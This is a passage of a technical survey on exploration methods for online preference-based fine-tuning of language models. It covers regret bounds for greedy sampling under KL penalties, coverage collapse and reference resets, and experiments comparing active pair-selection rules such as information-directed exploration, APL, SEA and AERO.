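|---|---|---|
| Range of the ratio to the reference model | 0.37 to 2.7 | 0.000045 to 22,000 |
| Lowest possible frequency of a response that the reference model gives once in 10,000 times | once in 27,000 | once in 220 million |

At β = 1, the learner keeps trying every response, but training can raise its penalised reward only slightly. By Hoeffding's lemma, the untrained reference model falls short of the penalised optimum by at most 1/(8β), which is 0.125 here. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) proves a similar bound for longer tasks.

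### Logarithmic regret without a bonus

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analyse a learner that repeats three steps:

1. Sample one response from the current policy and one from the reference model, and have the judge compare them.
2. Fit a reward r̂ to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
3. Switch to the optimal policy for r̂ under the KL penalty.

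"Greedy" here means that the learner treats its estimate as correct, though it still samples its responses at random. XPO collects its pairs in the same way but adds an optimism term to the loss.

If the true reward is one of N candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret on the penalised objective is at most of order

exp(1/β) · d · log(NT/δ),

where d is a version of the eluder dimension that grows at most logarithmically with T for linear rewards. Growth of this kind is far slower than √T. Going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles log T but multiplies √T by 32. Wu and colleagues prove a similar bound for general preferences, where the goal is the equilibrium of a two-player game.

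Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove the eluder dimension with a short proof:

1. Near the optimum, the penalised objective is flat, so a small error in the reward costs only its square. The loss in a round is at most 1/β times the mean squared error of r̂, averaged over the responses of some policy π′. This π′ is the optimal policy for a reward between r̂ and the true one.
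2. The estimate fits the past data. Summed over the t policies used so far, its mean squared errors come to at most order log(NT/δ), so their average is that amount divided by t.
3. Both π′ and the past policies obey the ratio bound, so π′ gives no response more than exp(2/β) times as often as any past policy did. The error in step 1 is therefore at most exp(2/β) times the average in step 2.
4. Adding up 1/t over T rounds gives about log T.

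The total loss is of order (1/β) · exp(2/β) · log T · log(NT/δ). These steps are for observed rewards, but Wang and colleagues obtain the same order for Bradley–Terry comparisons. They also trace the constants in the earlier proof and find that it too gives (1/β) · exp(2/β), which is larger than the exp(1/β) stated in its theorem. Without a penalty, step 1 fails and the loss is proportional to the error itself. The error shrinks only as 1/√t, so the total loss grows as √T.

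The bound still depends on the size of the problem through log N, which is roughly proportional to K when there are K unrelated responses. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that no method can guarantee regret below order (K/β) · log T, even if it observes rewards. They also show that once 1/β exceeds √(T/K), the regret is of order √(KT) instead of logarithmic in T. With 100 responses and a million rounds, the threshold is β = 0.01.

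### What a bonus still buys

The factor (1/β) · exp(2/β) is 7.4 at β = 1 and 4.9 billion at β = 0.1. Ignoring constants, with 1,000 candidate rewards and δ = 0.05, the bound at β = 0.1 does not rule out an average loss of 1, the whole range of rewards, until nearly 6 trillion rounds have passed.

An optimistic learner's bound has the eluder dimension in place of exp(2/β) · log T. For linear rewards, the greedy bound is therefore smaller when there are more than about exp(2/β) features. This threshold is about 7 features at β = 1 and 485 million at β = 0.1. In a small simulation, Wang and colleagues also found that greedy sampling did better under strong penalties and optimism did better under weak ones.

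Wu and colleagues leave open whether greedy sampling needs the exponential factor. An example from Xie and colleagues suggests that it needs something similar. In that example, which has only two responses, online DPO can fail for a time exponential in 1/β. Drawing the second response of each pair from the reference model, as greedy sampling does, would hardly help, because that model almost never produces the better response.

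### Other preferences and other penalties

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, extend the argument to judges whose preferences form cycles. In their model, y beats y′ with probability

μ(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′)),

where μ is a known increasing function, such as the logistic function, and Θ is an unknown matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. For example, let each response have two features, and let Θ have rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Three responses whose feature vectors have length 1 and point 120° apart then form a cycle, in which each beats the next 70% of the time.

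Greedy sampling in this model has regret of order (1/β) · d⁴ · (log T)²/C_min for d features, ignoring other logarithmic factors. The proof works for any strongly convex penalty, because strong convexity alone makes the loss quadratic in the estimation error. The bound has no exponential factor, but it assumes the available responses cover the feature space well. When they barely do, C_min is small and the bound is large.

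*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Bradley–Terry model but replaces the KL penalty with the average of f(u) over the reference model's responses, where u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) and f is a convex function. The paper proves logarithmic regret, but for an algorithm with an optimism bonus. A second method omits the bonus and samples according to how sensitive the optimal policy is to changes in the reward. Its final policy falls short of the optimum by order 1/T.

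The regret bound contains a constant that depends on f. Its definition works out to the largest value of 1/(u · f″(u)) over the optimal policies for the candidate rewards and mixtures of them:

| Penalty | 1/(u · f″(u)) |
|---|---|
| KL | 1 |
| KL plus chi-squared | 1/(1 + 2u) |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1 + u |
| Forward KL | u |

Forward KL can make this constant large. Suppose the reference model gives the best response once in 10,000 samples, that response has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and β = 1. The optimal policy under forward KL gives the best response 100 times as often as the reference model does, so the constant is at least 100.

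The theorem excludes total variation and the plain chi-squared penalty. With the chi-squared penalty, the optimal policy can give a response zero probability, and a greedy learner that did so by mistake might never try that response again.

### Regret that stays bounded for ever

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that a greedy learner, which draws both responses from its current policy, can keep its total regret below a fixed number however long it runs. The result extends to an idealised version of online DPO. But the paper defines regret differently, as the reward the learner would lose by giving the response its estimate ranks highest, so the random responses it generates during training do not count.

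The theorem's two main conditions are that the candidate rewards form a compact set of continuous functions and that, under every candidate, the best response to each prompt beats every other by at least some fixed margin. A small enough error in the estimated reward then doesn't change which response ranks first. The probability of ranking the wrong response first falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so the expected losses add up to a finite total.

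The second condition, which forbids ties for the best response, is much stronger than it looks. When one candidate reward changes gradually into another, for instance as the weights of a neural network change, the best response cannot change without a tie along the way. If such a path connects all the candidates, they must all have the same best response, and the learner has nothing to find out. The theorem is therefore informative only for classes with gaps, such as a finite list of rewards. The class in Kang's own simulation violates the condition, as the paper acknowledges, because it includes a reward of zero for everything.

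For pairwise comparisons, the bound also contains the factor exp(8B/β), where B limits the size of the rewards. With B = 1, this factor is about 3,000 at β = 1 and 5 × 10³⁴ at β = 0.1.

### When the aim is the reward itself

A developer may want the highest reward and use the penalty only to stabilise training. If the reference model gives the best response with probability p, always giving that response would incur a penalty of β · log(1/p). The penalised optimum must do at least as well on reward minus penalty, so its reward is at most β · log(1/p) below the maximum. Setting β = ε/log(1/p) therefore guarantees a shortfall of at most ε, and some problems require β to be nearly that small.

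With this β, the factor exp(2/β) in the greedy bound becomes (1/p)^(2/ε). For p = 1/10,000 and ε = 0.1, β is about 0.011 and the factor is 10⁸⁰.

The faster rate disappears even when exploration costs nothing. Liu studies a learner with known rewards and a simulator that it can start from any state. With K state-action pairs and an effective task length of H steps, it needs on the order of

K · H³ / (ε · max(ε, β))

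simulated steps to come within ε of the penalised optimum. For K = 100, H = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is 10 million at β = 1 and 1 billion once β is at or below 0.01. A learner that shrinks β along with ε to approach the unpenalised optimum is always in the second regime, where halving ε quadruples the work.

### Coverage collapse

Gradient training can go wrong even without sampling error. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, with exact gradients and observed rewards. It measures a policy's coverage C by the average number of responses needed to get an optimal one.

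For every ε up to 1/64, there is a task with a single prompt and a reference model with C at most 6 for which C rises during training to exp(Θ(1/√ε)), where Θ hides a constant factor in the exponent. With a learning rate α of at most 1/5, the policy needs at least on the order of C/(α√ε) steps to become and stay ε-optimal, where C is the raised value. This holds without a penalty and with a KL penalty of any strength towards the original reference model, even though 25 samples from the original reference model would include an optimal response about 99% of the time.

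A simpler example shows how training can reduce coverage. Each step changes the score (the logit) of a response in proportion to

π(y) · [r(y) − average reward].

Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 0.2, another has reward 0.9 and probability 0.6, and 20 bad responses with reward 0 split the remaining probability equally. The average reward is 0.74, so the push is 0.052 for the best response and 0.096 for the second best. A response gains probability only if its push exceeds the probability-weighted average push, which is 0.067. The best response therefore becomes rarer, even though the expected reward rises. In Huang and colleagues' task, it becomes exponentially rare. Its push is proportional to its probability, so it then takes exponentially long to recover.

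A fixed penalty does not prevent this. To allow an ε-optimal policy in that task, β has to be of order ε, and such a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after coverage has collapsed.

The remedy is to reset the reference model. The learner solves a problem with a strong penalty, makes the resulting policy the new reference, and repeats. If it solves every stage exactly, the policy after t stages is

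π_t(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(t · r(x, y)/β),

so 100 stages at β = 1 lead to the same policy as a single problem at β = 0.01. But each stage asks only for a small change, and optimal responses become more common at every stage. The shortfall in reward is at most β · log(C)/t, where C is the coverage of the original model. With C = 6 and β = 1, it falls below 0.01 after 180 stages.

Huang and colleagues prove nearly the same rate when each stage ends close enough to its target. For most prompts, every policy during training then gives optimal responses at least half as often as the original model did. When policies and rewards use the same fixed features, a version of PPO with resets needs on the order of 1/ε³ gradient steps on the task where REINFORCE fails. Ignoring constants, that is a billion steps at ε = 0.001, compared with about 5 × 10¹³ for exp(1/√ε). DeepSeek and Kimi have used resets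 when training their language models, and SELM also replaces its reference model after every round.

### Where the results conflict

The theorems on greedy sampling and coverage collapse are consistent. Greedy sampling has logarithmic regret relative to the best penalised policy when β is fixed. The collapse result concerns the reward itself, which requires β to be of order ε. At β = ε = 0.0001, the ratio bound still holds, but it allows a response's probability to fall by a factor of exp(10,000), so a collapse by a factor of about exp(100) is well within the bound.

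They also measure different quantities. Wu and colleagues count comparisons and assume that the learner finds the best-fitting reward and its optimal policy exactly in every round. Huang and colleagues give the learner exact gradients, which removes sampling error, and count the steps needed to reach the optimum. The collapse they describe happens during the optimisation that the greedy theorems assume is exact. Training a language model this way requires both comparisons and optimisation steps.

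The two papers disagree about what a penalty towards a fixed reference model can achieve. Wu and colleagues rely on it to make a bonus unnecessary, while Huang and colleagues show that it may fail to preserve coverage and recommend resetting the reference as training proceeds. The right choice depends on the penalty's purpose. If the developer distrusts the judge's verdicts on unusual responses, the policy should stay near the original model, and resets would undermine this because T resets weaken the penalty to β/T. If only the reward matters, resets avoid the need for a very small β, which would make the greedy bound extremely large.

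The two approaches could also be combined. At β = 1, the exponential factor is harmless, so a learner could fit a reward to fresh comparisons in each stage and then reset the reference. The loss on the penalised objective is exactly β times the KL divergence that Huang and colleagues require to be small. Combining their condition with the greedy error bound suggests that about C · log(N)/ε³ comparisons would be enough, ignoring constants and other logarithms. Neither paper states such a theorem, and the learner would still need to find the best-fitting reward and its optimal policy in every stage.

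## Tests against the simpler exploration used for language models

Developers of language models often explore by sampling several responses to each prompt and using a simple rule to choose which two the judge compares. This approach uses no exploration bonus or policy cover and has no provable guarantee. A provable method is worth the extra work only if it beats such rules, and few experiments have directly tested whether it does.

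### Simple rules for choosing comparisons

The easiest way to get more varied responses is to raise the sampling temperature. The model divides each token's log-probability by the temperature before sampling, so a token that is nine times as likely as another at temperature 1 is only three times as likely at temperature 2. Top-K sampling excludes very unlikely tokens by choosing only among the K most likely ones. Neither setting depends on what the judge has already seen.

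A developer can also draw many responses and compare the best with the worst. The UltraFeedback dataset uses a similar rule, in which a judge scores four responses from different models and the best is paired with one of the other three at random. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open models Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 were trained on pairs made this way. The developers of Olmo 3 paired a large model's response with one from a small model of the same family. They assumed the large model's response was better, so they needed no judge.

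Other rules select responses whose rewards are uncertain. One way to estimate this uncertainty is to train several reward models from different random starting weights. Their scores tend to be similar for responses like those already compared and to differ for others. With a linear reward, the scores from random draws like those of Wu and Sun differ in proportion to the elliptical width. Trained ensembles only approximate this, so the guarantees do not carry over to them.

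Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used this kind of disagreement in simulated robot tasks with a scripted teacher. They trained three reward models and added the standard deviation of their predictions to the reward as a bonus. With this bonus, success rose from 94% to 99% at opening a drawer, using 5,000 comparisons, and from 80% to 100% in a sweeping task, using 10,000. The 80% is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what four runs at 100% and one at 0% would produce.

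Active Preference Learning (APL), a method from 2024, needs no reward model. It first selects the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated as the average of −log π(y|x) over a few sampled responses. It then selects pairs using the reward gap implied by the policy's own probabilities. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) implements this step by choosing the pairs with the widest gap. *CoAct* (2026) describes the opposite rule, which chooses the cases where the model is least certain of the preference.

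### Matching 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000

Earlier work on active exploration had reduced the number of labels by a factor of two to five. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) reported a reduction of more than tenfold. The Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on 200,000 prompts, with one judgement per prompt. They simulated each judgement by scoring both responses with a reward model, which was built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, and then sampling the winner from the Bradley–Terry model.

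They compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Source of the responses | When the model learns | Pair shown to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | After all judgements are in | Two random responses |
| Periodic | Latest policy, renewed every 25,600 judgements | From scratch at each renewal | Two random responses |
| Online | Current policy | After every 64 judgements | Two random responses out of 16 |
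| Information-directed | Current policy | After every 64 judgements | The two out of 16 with the most uncertain result |

All four train a reward model on the judgements and use it to improve the policy. For information-directed exploration, Asghari and colleagues added an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model, which increased its size by less than 5%. Each network predicts how likely one response is to beat another. The algorithm calculates the variance of these predictions for every pair and selects the pair with the largest variance for judgement.

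In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about water intake is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the smallest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a judgement between them would reveal almost nothing. The pair with the largest variance is "positive" and "Neutral".

Using the variance of win probabilities instead of reward gaps also avoids lopsided comparisons. Suppose half the networks estimate the reward gap for one pair at 4 and the other half at 8. The corresponding win probabilities are 98.2% and 99.97%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. For a second pair, the estimates are −1 and 1. These are closer together, but the standard deviation of the win probabilities is 23 points, so the rule ranks the second pair higher. The rule roughly multiplies the elliptical width by the slope of the logistic function.

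With fewer than 20,000 judgements, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The paper also projects a 1,000-fold saving at a million judgements. That figure comes from fitting the formula

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to each curve, where n is the number of judgements and a and b are fitted constants. For the projection to hold, the offline curve has to follow the formula up to a billion judgements, 5,000 times as many as in the experiment.

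### What produces the saving

The tenfold figure compares the best algorithm with offline training, so it combines several changes. Online updating alone improved results a lot, because the judge received responses from an improving policy. But the online algorithm also uses its reward model more. Its policy learns from the best and worst of 16 responses, including responses to extra prompts that the judge never receives, while the offline policy learns from random pairs.

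Online training also needed a correction that Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. The policy update multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by

P(y beats y′) − 1/2 + ε,

where ε is a small positive number. Every pair appears in both orders. With a win probability of 0.6 and no nudge, the winner gets a weight of 0.1 and the loser −0.1. With ε = 0.05, the weights are 0.15 and −0.05. Without the nudge, performance eventually collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave a worse final model.

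A plausible explanation is that lowering the probability of losing responses moves probability to text the model has never sampled, and the nudge counteracts this. XPO's exploration term, by contrast, lowers the probability of sampled responses. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy without a separate reward model, as XPO, SELM, COPO and DEPO do. Their best such version beat offline training but fell well short of the online algorithm.

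The comparison between online and information-directed training isolates the effect of how pairs are chosen fairly well. The information-directed version also has a larger output network, but that network did not help the other algorithms. Asghari and colleagues describe the gain from choosing pairs by uncertainty as large, but they do not report separately how many labels it saves.

Information-directed exploration mainly saves judgements, while the number of generated responses is similar to that of offline training. According to the paper, online training generates about 32 responses per judgement and offline training about 4. Reaching the same win rate therefore takes up to 640,000 responses with information-directed exploration and about 800,000 offline.

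### Random pairs as a baseline

Oh and colleagues compared APL with random pair selection in online DPO. They used four models with up to 7 billion parameters, three tasks (harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions) and six judges, from a small reward model to GPT-5. Each run used about 10,000 labels. Both versions trained on fresh responses from the current policy, so they differed only in how they selected prompts and pairs.

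The table shows some of the results. The win rate is against the starting model, and the last two columns give the change, in percentage points, in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, APL | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
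| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Random pairs gave a higher average win rate than APL in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. APL also took about 20 times as long per cycle, 181 seconds compared with 9, because it had to generate and score more candidates.

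Oh and colleagues suggest that APL could help protect against collapse. On the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B lost about 10 points of benchmark accuracy with random pairs and the Beaver judge but almost nothing with APL. Accuracy with random pairs had a standard deviation of 15.9 points over three runs, which is consistent with one run losing about 28 points and the other two almost none. On the general-instruction task, however, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points with either method under the Skywork judge, and Llama collapsed only with APL under the DeBERTa judge. Three runs per setting are too few to show that APL prevents such failures.

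The collapses also show that a win rate can be very misleading. In one run, Gemma-2B gradually learned to give shorter answers, until all 16 sampled responses were empty. The Beaver judge still preferred these empty responses to the starting model's responses more than 70% of the time.

### Why the two results are compatible

Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold saving against offline training. Oh and colleagues used a baseline that was already online, so it is closer to the DeepMind team's third algorithm than to its first. A developer can therefore benefit greatly from switching to online training without benefiting further from APL.

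The two papers reach different conclusions about whether choosing the pair adds anything, but they tested different rules. The DeepMind ensemble learns from the judgements and selects pairs on which its members disagree. APL uses only the policy's own probabilities, and its final step picks pairs whose result the policy predicts with high confidence. If the implied reward gap is 3, DPO gives the comparison a gradient weight of 0.05 when the judge agrees with the policy and 0.95 when the judge disagrees. APL's rule is therefore good at finding confident mistakes, but if there are few of them, most of the labels change the policy little.

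*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared both kinds of rule within one training system. Its method, SEA, picks the first response by Thompson sampling, drawing one reward model at random from an ensemble and taking the response that model scores highest. The second response is the one whose comparison with the first has the most uncertain outcome. On a summarisation task, APL learned much faster than random online DPO with a 1-billion-parameter model but did no better with 6.9 billion. XPO helped slightly at the smallest size and fell behind at the larger ones. SEA stayed ahead at all three sizes and needed between a half and a fifth as many labels as random sampling to reach given win rates.

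This supports the idea that the choice of uncertainty measure matters. SEA also trains on labels from its own ensemble, which gives it a further advantage, but at the smallest model size its choice of pairs helped even without those labels. The results also depend on the judge. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead of their reward model, APL learned quickly at first but then fell behind random sampling.

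Oh and colleagues suggest that a strong starting model may also leave little for exploration to find. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) provides some support for this in search agents that observe a task reward. Training with a bonus for retrieving a new set of documents improved the agents less than training with the task reward alone. The starting model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of queries per problem. However, the run with the bonus stopped after 700 of its 1,000 planned steps.

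### A good comparison for the theory can be a poor training example

The best rule for choosing which responses to compare also depends on whether the goal is low regret during training or a good final policy. Liu and colleagues found that comparing two responses that each looked best to some member of the ensemble gave the best responses during training. The final policy was better when the second response was chosen for its uncertainty, even if it was weak.

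Melikidze and colleagues tested nine rules on responses from a pool of 30 models. For each rule, they trained one language model with DPO and one separate reward model on the resulting pairs. The table shows eight of the rules, with gains over the starting model in percentage points. The DPO column averages four benchmarks, and the last column gives results from a test of reward models.

| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | DPO | Reward model |
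|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Best against worst | 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Large Qwen model against small | 0 | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| InfoMax | 2 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +12.0 | +33.9 |

InfoMax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB come from the theory of duelling bandits and have guarantees, but all three did worse than random selection at choosing training pairs for DPO. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found good responses, as their theory predicts, but they often paired two strong ones, and DPO learns more when one response is clearly better. The team that ran the tests also designed two rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, which use an ensemble's uncertainty to find a pair in which one response may be much better than the other.

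This complicates the advice to choose closely matched opponents. Close contests help GINOP and SI-CDB estimate the reward, but DPO uses the pair as a training example. Even for the reward model, InfoMax beat random pairs by less than 2 points, the margin that Melikidze and colleagues regard as significant. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a bound on the number of labels that depends on how hard the particular problem is, but this bound too concerns learning the reward.

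The ranking also changes with the training loss. Random pairs and double Thompson sampling did much better with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, although they needed large datasets. Because the responses came from other models, the experiment tests the choice of pairs but not whether a model can discover better responses itself.

### Counting labels, responses and computing time

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) compared a count-based bonus with random sampling and with an ensemble. In the paper's own method, also called AERO, 20 reward models vote for the best of 20 responses. The judge compares two responses if the votes are split, and the ensemble supplies the label if they mostly agree. Of 6,381 ensemble labels checked, 76% matched the judge's.

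The table gives totals over three runs with Llama-3.2-1B, and the final length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Method | Judgements | Responses generated | GPU-hours | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 192,000 | 0.38 million | 67 | 8.8% |
| COPO, adapted | 192,000 | 0.58 million | 100 | 11.1% |
| SEA | 136,000 | 3.84 million | 170 | 11.5% |
| AERO | 82,000 | 3.84 million | 160 | 11.7% |

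The last three win rates are averages with standard errors of 0.4 to 0.5 points, so they are practically tied. The figure for online DPO comes from a single run, which had reached 10.2% at an earlier checkpoint. In single runs with Llama-3-8B, COPO ended at 38.9% and online DPO at 40.5%, while SEA and AERO both reached 44.4%.

This is not a fair test of COPO's theory, because the bonus never shrank as the learner tried a response more often. Singhal and colleagues trained the coin-flipping network on 5,000 responses from the starting model and then froze it. They also tried updating the network during training, but that version did slightly worse.

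Two of the checks in the AERO experiments are useful for other experiments. The first plotted win rates on held-out prompts against GPU-hours. AERO overtook online DPO after about 12 GPU-hours per run, so its advantage did not depend on using more computing time. The second compared AERO with sending the same share of prompts to the judge at random. AERO did better at every label budget, which shows that the ensemble's disagreement carried useful information.

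The number of labels may matter less than these comparisons suggest. In a single run that sent only the 15% most disputed prompts to the judge, the model reached a win rate of 66% with 10,400 labels, while the standard version reached about 64% with 27,000. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 17.0%, and the four trained versions scored between 15.1% and 17.7%.

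### A provable exploration policy on 7-billion-parameter models

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) tests the theory more directly. Its method, PbPO, trains a second policy only to explore. This policy maximises the elliptical width of the difference between its average features and those of the previous main policy, much as REGIME selects the widest pair. The judge compares one response from each. For d features and K rounds, the regret is of order κd√K, where κ is the inverse of the curvature constant. The regret counts only the main policy, so bad responses from the exploring policy do not add to it.

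With about 9,600 judgements from GPT-4, PbPO raised LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks to 57.1%, compared with 50.8% for online DPO. On Qwen2-7B, PbPO reached 71.8% and online DPO 67.2%. When Jia removed the exploring policy and drew both responses from the main policy's previous version, performance levelled off at a lower level on every task tested. This suggests that exploration helped, although the full method also has to train a second 7-billion-parameter policy.

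Removing another part of PbPO reduced performance more. In that part, the main policy maximises its advantage over the previous policy under the least favourable reward that still fits the judgements. Jia calls this "reward-aware exploration", but it is the pessimism that Zhu and colleagues recommend for fixed datasets. Much of PbPO's lead over online DPO may therefore come from pessimism about the reward estimate.

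### What would isolate the value of a provable bonus

A clean experiment would change only the exploration rule and keep the starting model, training method, number of labels and computing time the same. Li and colleagues used one training loop for GEB, XPO, SELM and VPO, but they did not include an ensemble used to choose comparisons. An ensemble is a stronger baseline than random sampling, which it beat in several of these experiments. If a rule needs extra computing time, the random baseline should get the same amount, for example to generate more responses or train longer.

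Such an experiment also needs a control like AERO's random selection. One could calculate the bonus for every response, then shuffle the values among responses to the same prompt. The shuffled bonus would have the same average size and a similar effect on the stability of training, but would contain no information about what the learner has already tried. If it worked equally well, the gain would not come from exploration.

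The judges should be people, or at least the final evaluation should use a different judge from training. Asghari and colleagues' simulated judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the learner's reward model assumes the same formula. The judge in *AERO* never contradicts itself. Real people are less consistent, and their errors might make it less worthwhile to ask about the closest pairs. A second judge would also help detect failures like Gemma's empty responses.

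Most importantly, the tasks should include some where the starting model rarely succeeds. Xie and colleagues prove that passive exploration can fail in this setting. Choosing among sampled responses hardly helps. If a good response has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a set of 16 samples contains it 0.16% of the time. A rule for picking pairs can only select from the responses sampled, so exploration has to change what the policy generates.

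Li and colleagues' mathematics test removed some easy problems by leaving out those the model could solve within two attempts. But a problem that the model solves once in ten attempts on average still passes that filter 81% of the time, and random sampling would soon find a solution. A stricter test would keep only problems the model failed to solve in a thousand attempts and measure how many responses and judgements each method needs before its first correct answer.
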